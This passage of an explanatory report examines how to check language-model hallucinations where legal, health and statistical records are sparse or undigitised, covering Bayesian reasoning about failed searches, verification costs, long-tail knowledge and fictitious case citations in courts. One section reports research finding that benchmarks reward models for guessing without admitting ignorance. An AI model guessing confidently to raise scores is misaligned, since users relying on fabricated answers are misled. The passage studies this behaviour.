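# Checking AI hallucinations where authoritative records are sparse or undigitised

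## What a check requires and what it costs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent and often right, but its wording gives little help in telling true statements from false ones. To check a statement, a reader needs a source outside the model, such as a law report, a death register, a treatment guideline or the back issues of a newspaper. Such a source is an authoritative record if it settles the question for the people who rely on it. A check takes longer and proves less where these records are patchy, missing or held on paper in a distant library than where they are complete, free and searchable within seconds.

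### Hallucinations, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or unsupported by its claimed source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

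A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, which has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024. A faithfulness error is a statement that conflicts with, or finds no support in, a text supplied to the model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019. A statement can be unfaithful but true, as when a model correctly names Paris as the host of the 2024 Olympics although the supplied document names another city.

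Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treated faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and used factuality to mean agreement with world knowledge, while *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counted both unfaithful and factually wrong output as hallucination. Bang and colleagues object to this grouping and do not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, because it matches the training data. The distinction matters more to developers, who need different remedies for fabricated answers and outdated ones, than to users, who cannot inspect the training data and get a wrong answer either way.

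A checker can find a faithfulness error by comparing the output with a text already at hand. A lawyer in any country, for example, can compare a summary with the judgment itself. Checking factuality requires what Bang and colleagues call an oracle external to the model, so sparse records mainly affect factuality checks. Without a reasonably full list of judgments, nobody can establish that a cited judgment exists.

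### Four states of a record

The record a checker needs is in one of four states: searchable online; online but scanned, incomplete or behind a paywall; in print only; or never created.

A database can hold nearly all of one court's judgments and still miss about a fifth of judgments overall. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), a publisher of law reports, tracked the official database Find Case Law through its first year, to April 2023. ICLR's *Publication of listed judgments* reports that the database held 97% of listed judgments from the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal in London and 85% from the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to government decisions. The average over all courts was just under 80%.

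Older and unlisted material is harder to check. Hoadley, Tomlinson and colleagues (2022), in *How public is public law?*, looked for 5,408 Administrative Court judgments from 2015 to 2020 on BAILII, then the main free source of British case law. They used each judgment's neutral citation, the unique number the court gives it, to build the web address where the text should have been. Only 3,001 judgments, or 55%, were there. The rest were presumably behind commercial publishers' paywalls. Most of the missing judgments seem to have been delivered orally straight after the argument, and transcripts of these have to be bought from a private agency. Scanned pages are also difficult, because search engines cannot find words in them until software has converted the images to text. AfricanLII's *LIIs in Africa Impact Report 2020* (2022) lists more keyword-searchable scans among the next investments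 that free African law collections need.

Readers can still check a model's answer against printed records, but they have to travel to them or find a librarian who will help. Older English court records are on paper, and The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* directs readers to a catalogue where they can locate the file but not search its contents. In much of Africa, laws in force are also on paper. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that legislation on the continent is usually available only as parliament first passed it, and often not in digital form. A reader who compares a model's answer with the original text of an act may therefore confirm a rule that parliament has since amended.

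Some records were never made. A spoken judgment without a transcript, for example, leaves no text to search. The largest such gaps are in health. The World Health Organization's yearly report, *World health statistics 2026*, estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause for about 21 million of those deaths, and only about 12 million had a cause precise enough to be meaningful. Some of the others may have a certificate in a local office, but many have no record to look up.

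### Confirmed, refuted, unresolved

A check confirms a claim, refutes it or leaves it unresolved. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports all three outcomes. Ovcharov put 100 Ukrainian legal questions to several commercial models and checked the statute articles in their answers against a citation network extracted from the country's register of court decisions. Four articles had no match in the fullest version of that network, so Ovcharov looked them up in a separate registry of legislation. The registry contained article 210 of the Labour Code, a real provision that no collected judgment cited. Article 393 of the Housing Code cannot exist because the code ends at article 193, and article 1522 of the Civil Code is also beyond the end of its code. Article 261 of the Labour Code remained unresolved. Its number is within the code's range, but no edition in the registry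 has a text for it, which could mean that the article was repealed or that the collection of old editions is incomplete.

Ovcharov could reject the Housing Code citation only by knowing where the code ends, because the empty search alone was not enough. In database theory, the closed-world assumption treats whatever is missing from a source as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) illustrates the open-world assumption with a database that holds 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, the database can return only "maybe", however absurd the idea. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes how many real sources lie in between, with some parts that can be treated as closed and others that can't. A numbered legal code can be treated as closed beyond its last number, but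 a collection of judgments can almost never be treated as closed.

It is easy to confuse what is unknown with what is false. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave AI agents the same scenarios under different assumptions about whether the information was complete, with 960 test items in all. Some agents answered "unknown" even when told to treat missing information as false. People who audit references make the opposite mistake when they count every reference they can't find as an invention. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, guards against this by counting a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail and it also contains demonstrably false details. This rule protects honest authors, but an invented reference may remain unresolved if it contains nothing a reader can disprove.

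AI fabrications often concern subjects with few accessible records. *HAD* (2025) classifies hallucinations, separating statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications that present unverifiable information. A wrong date for a famous battle can be checked against many books, but there is no digital record to check an invented ruling against if the district court's archive is on paper.

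### What an empty search proves

How much, then, should a failed search count against a citation? Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the citation is fabricated. Let *c* be the coverage of the source, meaning the share of real items that it contains. A search never finds a fabricated citation, and it misses a real one with probability 1 − *c*. Bayes' rule then gives

P(fabricated | not found) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

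Suppose 200 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, so *p* = 0.2. If the source covers 99% of real citations, a search finds no record of the 200 fabricated citations or of 8 real ones, so a missing citation has a 200/208 probability of being fabricated, or about 0.96. If the source covers only half, 400 real citations are missing as well as the 200 fabricated ones, and the probability drops to 200/600, or about 0.33. A reader who treated every missing citation as fabricated would then reject two real citations for each fabricated one. These numbers are illustrative, but Hoadley and colleagues measured coverage close to one half for a London court.

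The prior chance matters as much as the coverage, as further illustrative values show:

| Prior chance of fabrication (*p*) | *c* = 0.99 | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

As models improve and *p* falls, a miss becomes weaker evidence, and a source has to be more complete to support the same conclusion.

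In Ovcharov's study, gaps in the record accounted for almost all the citations that first looked fabricated. When checked against an early version of the citation network, which held about 467,000 records, 15–21% of the citations from four commercial models looked fabricated. Ten weeks later, a new version held 331 million records drawn from 58 million decisions, and the rate for the same answers fell to 0.1–1.1%. For a fifth system, which retrieves legal texts before it answers, Ovcharov traced all 54 distinct citations that the smaller network had rejected and found that every one referred to a real article.

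Coverage also varies within a source, so a check needs the value of *c* for the kind of item in question. Ovcharov models the collection of records as random sampling. If a share *h* of all records has been collected, an article that *n* records cite is present with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At *h* = 0.01, this probability is 0.99 for an article with 500 citations but only about 0.1 for one with 10, so obscure provisions are the most likely to be missing. Ovcharov concedes that real collections do not grow at random, but the model reproduced the scores from the small network to within 0.018 on average.

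The formula also assumes that a search finds whatever the source holds, which is often false. If a search retrieves only a share *s* of the items present, *c* × *s* replaces *c*. With *p* = 0.2, *c* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.8, the probability that a missing citation is fabricated falls from 0.96 to 0.55. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) documents such a failure in its own first version, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no existing object. The software had garbled many of the identifiers when it extracted the citations from PDF files. When İlter went back to the source files and checked the doubtful cases by hand, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated. That audit separated "not found" from "not checked", so a lookup that broke down never counted as evidence against a reference.

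Auditors with very large samples can estimate how common fabricated references are across a whole literature, though not whether any single reference is fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers. The first search matched 95.1% of them, and many of the misses they inspected were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread. They cleaned up the entries and searched again, but still did not count all the remaining misses as fabricated. They treated the rate of unmatched references before chatbots came into wide use as the ordinary error of their procedure and counted only the rise above it. This method needs several years of comparable earlier records, which a country that is only now putting its judgments online does not have.

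A search can also make the opposite error and find something that is not real. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a nonexistent paper that had an entry in Google Scholar. Two of the fabricated references in İlter's audit combined invented authors with the correct identifier of a real paper, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even a check that would settle the matter costs money, time or expertise. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *q* the chance that a check exposes an error, *L* the loss from accepting one and *k* the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With a check it is *e* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, plus *k*. The check pays when

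*e* × *q* × *L* > *k*

Suppose, again for illustration, that one answer in ten is wrong, a check catches nine errors in ten, and an undetected error costs the user 500 in some currency. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 500 = 45 on average. A user who can check for 5 does so, and 1% of answers stay wrong unnoticed. A user of the same model for whom the same check costs 60 skips it, and 10% stay wrong unnoticed.

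The error rate *e* thus differs from the undetected error rate. If users check a share *a* of all answers and accept the rest, the undetected error rate is *e* × (1 − *a* × *q*). Laboratory tests of models measure *e*, but the harm comes from undetected errors, whose rate also depends on how much users check and how well. Counts of caught errors measure neither rate. In the example, a public list of caught errors, like those people keep of fabricated citations in court filings, could include up to 90 errors per 1,000 answers from the users who can check easily and none from the others, who have ten times as many undetected errors. Estimating the number of missed errors requires separate methods.

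The cost *k* rises with the depth of the check. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a first look catches the obvious errors with little effort, but going further means redoing the work, comparing it with outside sources or paying an expert. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives times for such work on legal questions. Marking the claims in a set of prepared answers and linking them to sources took 10 to 20 minutes per question, and review by a lawyer could add 20 to 40 minutes in difficult cases. Those estimates assume a narrow field of law and a set of sources that is already available. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) lists further obstacles in low-resource settings: unreliable connections, few local reference works, paywalls and expensive mobile data.

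Sparse records also lower *q*, which links the two formulas. If a failed search leaves a one-in-three chance of fabrication, many users will keep the citation, and the check will have exposed nothing. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the example, the gain shrinks from 45 to 15, so a check costing 20 is no longer worthwhile. A check costing 5 still is, but it leaves 7% undetected errors instead of 1%.

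Whether people check also depends on who bears the loss from an error. Lawyers now check AI drafts before filing, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), because sanctions and malpractice claims have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. When the loss falls on a client or patient instead, the person using the model may rationally skip a check that would be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. People without a lawyer bear the loss themselves but may lack the means to check, and Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that they may regard the model's answer as the best legal guidance they can get.

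The inequality omits a third choice, discarding the answer. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people handle AI-generated text, lets each simulated user accept, verify or discard an item depending on trust, stakes and remaining effort. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) proves for its own model that above a certain verification cost, checking is never the best option, and readers choose only between trusting the answer and ignoring it. A check that is too demanding can therefore lead to a correct answer being discarded, as well as to an undetected error. For a lawyer who needs a precedent by tomorrow, or a nurse with no specialist in reach, ignoring the answer also has a downside, which pushes them towards trusting it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds that a check has value only if its result could change what the user does next.

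Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show that as an answer gets longer and the effort for checking stays fixed, passing a partial check becomes weaker evidence about the whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims and one is false, a reader who tests five at random has a one in two chance of finding it. If it makes fifty claims and one is false, the chance is one in ten. For legal work, Yuvaraj (2025) concludes in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the manual checks lawyers must do often take up most of the time AI saves them.

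A survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria by Oyemike and colleagues only partly supports the inequality as a prediction of how people behave. Respondents who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers were more likely than the others to say that they verify (91.5% against 80.8%), which fits a higher perceived *e*. But trouble with data prices and connections, which should raise *k*, had little or no association with verification. The survey also relied on people's own reports of whether they verify at all, which could include typing the same question into a second chatbot, and it did not test whether the checks exposed any errors.

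### Language and jurisdiction

Poor records and low-resource languages often occur together, but they are separate conditions. A low-resource language has little digital text for training models and checking their output, however many people speak it. A low-resource jurisdiction is a legal system whose statutes and judgments are hard to find in full, current and searchable form.

Ukrainian has a far smaller presence online than English, yet Ovcharov could search 58 million decisions in Ukraine's national register. Nigeria is closer to the reverse. Its superior courts work in English, the language that models handle best, but a research guide from Oxford's Bodleian Libraries warns that holdings of African law reports vary greatly from country to country, and notes that a volume of Lagos High Court reports was missing from a major digital law library as of 2023. Legal information institutes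 fill part of the gap. According to mySociety's *The state of African Legal Information Institutes*, they publish laws and judgments free online in more than 60 countries, and in many of those countries the alternative is a subscription or costly print. Sixty percent of the African institutes' users told AfricanLII that they had no access to a commercial alternative. In a survey cited in Laws.Africa's *Open Access to African Legal Information*, the governments of over 90% of the African countries covered do not provide the essentials of free access to law.

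The two conditions enter the formulas in different places. A language with little written material affects what a model could learn, and so *e*, as well as the reader's chance of finding a local source to compare with the answer. A poorly published legal system lowers *c* and raises *k*, whatever the language of the question. A lawyer in Lagos can get a fluent answer in English within seconds and then need a day in a library to find out whether the case it cites exists. A test that sorted users by language alone would miss this difficulty, because it would count the lawyer among the best served in the world.

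## Why models make more errors about places with few published sources

A language model learns facts from its training text, much of it collected from the web. The more often that text repeats a fact, the more likely the model is to reproduce it correctly. If a country publishes few of its judgments, statistics or news reports online, facts about it appear less often in the training text, which raises the error rate *e* before anyone checks an answer.

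### Rare facts in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant documents in its training text. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

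To test whether the number of relevant training documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. They also doubted that more web text would help much, because facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in others.

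Those models are now old. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Software looked up the references and scored each from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 open models of known size, this formula accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores:

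quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. According to these coefficients, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need to be about thirty times larger to reach 0.90 on the second topic. But the low score is based on only about ten references, and with 32 publications on the topic, the model had few relevant ones to name. Across all 24 topics, this model's scores had almost no correlation with the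 number of publications. The strongest models may therefore score lower mainly on topics with the fewest publications.

A model may also fail to recall a rare fact that it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the stored facts, it could recall 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20 points for the least visited pages and 11 points for the most visited.

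In models built to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. Thinking is therefore more likely to help with obscure facts that have a Wikipedia page than with facts that have no page anywhere, and it will seldom produce the holding of a judgment that exists only on paper.

### What facts seen once reveal

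Most of the knowledge in web-scale training text appears infrequently, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower bound on errors from this pattern.

The argument starts from a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning the text gives that person's birthday only once. If so many birthdays appear just once, many others probably don't appear at all. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next statement is about someone new as 200/1,000, or 20%. A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If it still produces birthdays as freely as ordinary text does, it should get at least about 20% of them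 wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *r* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *r* is the singleton rate, *m* the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), *N* the number of training examples and δ the model's miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance. Similarly, a calibrated language model has δ close to zero. With *r* = 0.2, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.18.

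The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning no pattern connects them, and that the training text contains no errors. It also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when the training text is wrong or users ask about other things. The bound applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Later training can therefore reduce the error rate below the bound by making the model less calibrated.

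Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the argument on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on lists of film facts and varied how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false output rose from almost nothing to about 50%. False output also rose with this share in larger language models trained on short biographies. The exact relationship varied between models, so we can't predict a particular chatbot's error rate from the share of facts seen once.

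Kalai and Vempala point out that the argument gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. They expect this to hold for most academic publications, which authors, universities and indexes all list. Likewise, models should be less prone to errors about a famous supreme court ruling, which textbooks, newspapers and later judgments all repeat, than about a tenancy ruling from a provincial court, which might appear online only once. The risk is even greater for a ruling that exists only on paper, because it is missing from the text used to calculate the singleton rate. For a lawyer who asks mainly about such rulings, that rate could greatly underestimate the errors.

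### Why models answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage models from admitting that they don't know a fact. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, improves the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

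*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c* − 9(1 − *c*). This is positive only when *c* is above 0.9, so the model does best by answering when it is more than 90% confident and otherwise admitting that it does not know.

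Most of a model's guesses are right on subjects its training text covers well, so guessing does little damage there. Guessing produces many more wrong answers about a place the text barely mentions, and those answers may sound just as confident.

### When a model can search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they no longer depend only on memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, with the largest gains on rare facts. Gains were also largest on rare facts when an ordinary search program picked three paragraphs, though the program was somewhat worse at finding paragraphs about those facts.

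When a model can search the web, its answers are limited by what is online and findable rather than by what it remembers. Searching should help most with an obscure judgment that a court has published as searchable text. It helps less with a scan that search engines cannot read, and not at all with a volume held only in a court library. If only the unamended text of a statute is online, a model may summarise it faithfully and still misstate the law in force.

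Models with search are also rewarded for guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring applies to these models because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing useful. Legal research tools that retrieve documents, covered in a later section, have the same limits.

### Legal questions in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same legal problem gets an equally accurate answer in different places. Statutes would have been hard to compare directly because each legal system divides its law differently. They therefore used functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares each system's solutions.

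Curran and colleagues chose 100 Reddit posts from people seeking legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each as a short scenario without clues to its origin, so that they could set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One scenario concerns a tenant still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind popular chatbots in late 2024, to answer each question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. They asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent response, which gave 900 answers.

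Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries. They recorded a minor hallucination if the summary was right in most essential respects, such as when a model correctly gave California's 21-day limit for returning a deposit but cited the neighbouring subsection. They recorded anything worse as a major hallucination. In one Sydney answer, the model described a provision on arrest warrants for defendants who fail to appear, but the section it cited lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court after losing parole. The two lawyers' agreement was substantial on the answers they both labelled (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

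| Share of answers | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Major hallucination | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| No law named | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Any hallucination, among answers that named a law | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The last row, calculated from the published counts, leaves out replies saying that no written law applied, which the study's own rates count as free of hallucination. This doesn't change the order of the cities, but it matters more for comparing models, because Gemini gave 75 of the 86 such replies. Gemini's overall rate of 0.53 was close to GPT-4o's 0.52 and Claude's 0.56, but when it named a law, it made a mistake 71% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

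The differences between cities were statistically significant for all models combined. For each model separately, the differences in major hallucinations were also significant at the 5% level, but the differences in hallucinations of any kind were significant only for Claude.

Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The usual error was giving the wrong section number or misdescribing a real statute. Confirming that the act existed would have caught almost none of these errors, so the chance *q* that a check exposes an error depends on whether the user reads the provision itself.

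Among the Sydney answers, 39.4% of the 33 that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, contained errors. All 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, were wrong in some way. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain much more about a national law than about a state one.

Part of that gap could come from the subject, since housing had the highest error rate in all three cities. But the error rate for housing exceeded the rate for employment by 37 percentage points in Sydney, compared with only 12 in Los Angeles and 13 in London. Sydney's error rate for employment was 0.41, slightly lower than Los Angeles's 0.43. Sydney's disadvantage was therefore concentrated outside employment law, which is consistent with the explanation from training text but does not prove it.

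The size of the jurisdiction is a weaker explanation. Curran and colleagues contrast California's 39 million people with the 8 million of New South Wales, but England and Wales have more people than California, and London had more errors than Los Angeles. They also found that the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, against 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, so text about any one subject may keep repeating the same names. The researchers did not set out to establish the cause, and nobody outside the companies that built the models can inspect the training data.

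Repeating each question also showed that the chosen answer was wrong less often when more of the ten responses were identical. The rank correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure seems to come from comparing average error rates at each level of agreement, from one to ten, which makes the trend look stronger than it would across 900 separate answers. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but the level of agreement does not settle whether a particular answer is right.

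All three cities are large and English-speaking, with laws that the researchers could look up online. Curran and colleagues expect higher error rates in smaller jurisdictions and in languages with less text. Developers have since replaced the models the researchers tested, so the error rates describe late 2024, and the differences between places matter more than the rates themselves.

### Evidence from more countries

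Earlier tests had already found geographic differences, even within one English-speaking legal system. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots about US federal court cases. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Curran and colleagues add that accuracy also differed between the federal circuits, the regions served by different US appeals courts.

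*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models released in 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. It measured error as the absolute difference between the model's figure and the World Bank's, divided by the larger figure. The average error was 0.32 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and every model was less accurate for some regions than for others.

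A likely reason for the gap is that other texts repeat these World Bank figures for some countries far more often than for others. Missing official records cannot explain it, because the World Bank publishes the figures in the same form for rich and poor countries, so they are equally easy to check.

Tests of other kinds of facts show the same pattern. *TiEBe* (2025) contains over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models tended to recall more about regions with higher incomes and human development. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. The gap has persisted through several generations of models. On *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian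 content. North American items make up 78% of that test, so the weak results elsewhere barely affect the overall score.

Each of these tests needs an answer key, which its makers usually take from published sources. *TiEBe*, for instance, had to leave out regions where Wikipedia's yearly summaries of events are missing or have too few entries. The facts that models had the least chance to learn, such as the contents of an undigitised court archive, are therefore also the hardest to include in a test.

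## Checking a legal citation

When a lawyer cites a case that nobody can find, the judge's ruling often records who looked for it, where they looked and what explanation the lawyer gave. These rulings are therefore some of the most detailed evidence of what it takes to check a claim that may have come from a language model.

### Five questions about a citation

A lawyer who takes a case from a chatbot's answer has to check five things, each against a different record: whether the case exists, whether the citation leads to it, whether its text supports the claim, whether it is still good law, and whether it binds the court that will hear the argument.

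| Question | Record needed | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A near-complete list of judgments, or the court's own register | An invented case |
| Does the reference match? | The law report or database that the reference points to | An invented case with a real case's number |
| Does the text say what the answer claims? | The full text | A real case that decided something else |
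| Is it still good law? | Later judgments, and amendments published in the government gazette | An overruled case or an amended statute |
| Does it bind this court? | The rules on which courts bind which, and the full text | A foreign ruling or a dissent presented as binding |

Taranukhin and Shwartz use nearly the same conditions to define legal warrant, their term for the relation between a legal claim and a source that entitles someone to make the claim. They add that existence is a matter of degree, since a judgment can be real even if the quotation or numbered paragraph that an answer attributes to it is not.

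The first three questions all arose in a High Court case, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The claimant wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister relied on a case called *El Gendi v Camden*, which does not exist. The neutral citation she gave for it, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates. The same document cited four other cases that do not exist. She also wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the section says only that it "may". The barrister denied using AI for her research, and the judges could not establish where the cases had come from.

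The misstated section was harder to notice than the missing cases, because anyone who looked up its number would have found a real provision on the right subject. They would have had to read the wording to see the mistake. Haringey's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that five cases could not be found. He raised the section in a second letter two weeks later, after bringing in a barrister to help.

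### What a neutral citation can prove

A failed search for a case name proves little if the database is incomplete. Looking up the neutral citation given for *El Gendi* was more conclusive, because a court gives each number to only one judgment. The database listed the charity's case under number 2435, so the reference to *El Gendi* had to be wrong, even if other judgments were missing from the database.

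In a ruling of 28 July 2025, the Kenyan judge Kizito Magare said that the essence of the country's new reference system was to pin each case to a particular neutral citation (Muthoni, 2026, *Judges raise concern over lawyers use of AI in cases*). The case was a dispute over a debt of 97,200 shillings, and he found that one side's lawyer had cited fictitious decisions, "mostly generated from artificial intelligence". He threw out that side's case with costs of 45,000 shillings.

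A reader can compare a Kenyan citation with several details in Kenya Law's *High Court* (2025), an online list of that court's judgments. For example, the entry for *Birgen v Republic* gives the neutral citation [2025] KEHC 15313 (KLR), where KEHC stands for the High Court and 15313 is the judgment number. It also gives the court's file number for the appeal and the date of the judgment, 30 October 2025. An invented citation is unlikely to match a real judgment on all of these. The judgment number also saves a long search, since the list for October 2025 alone has 2,048 judgments.

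Looking up a neutral citation by its number works only if the database holds the judgment with that number. If the search finds nothing, the reader must still judge whether the citation is false or the judgment is missing from the database. Older cases usually have no neutral citation, but the reader can check the volume and page of a law report instead if they can get the volume.

A mismatch shows that the reference is wrong, but the case may still be real, because lawyers also mistype references to genuine cases. The barrister in *Ayinde* later said she had meant a 2009 case against Birmingham, but by her own account that case concerned a different subsection. The judges did not accept that she had simply mislabelled real authorities. A reader who finds a mismatch should still search for the names, court and date before concluding that the case is invented.

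### Why misread and outdated law is harder to catch

Suppose a lawyer with good databases needs 2 minutes to look up a case, 1 minute to check that the reference matches, 20 to read the judgment, 15 to search for later law and 2 to work out whether the case binds the court. The lawyer can reject an invented case after 2 minutes. A real case that does not support the claim takes 23 minutes to catch, and a case that a higher court has since overruled takes 38. A sound citation takes the full 40 minutes because the lawyer has to complete every check. Lawyers who check only that a case exists save 38 minutes on each sound citation, but they miss every error except invented cases.

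Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example of an error that such a quick check would miss. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot agrees and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for appeals in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A program that checked only whether the cited rule exists, or whether it mentions 30 days, would accept the answer. A user who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

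To test their labels for such errors, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions and examined 42 pairs of claims and sources. They deliberately had the simplest answers cite real sources on the right topic, so the exercise shows that a real citation can accompany an unsupported claim, but not how often this happens in practice. Curran and colleagues' test in three cities better indicates the frequency, since very few of the errors they found were invented laws. They asked for written laws, and the proportions may differ for court cases.

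Whether a case is still good law depends on what later courts have done. Here, missing records have the opposite effect from the one they have when a reader looks for the case itself. If the case is missing from a database, the reader becomes suspicious. If a later judgment that overruled it is missing, the reader is reassured. Let *o* be the chance, before any search, that a later court has overruled the case, and let *c* be the share of later judgments that the source holds. If a search finds no overruling, the remaining risk is

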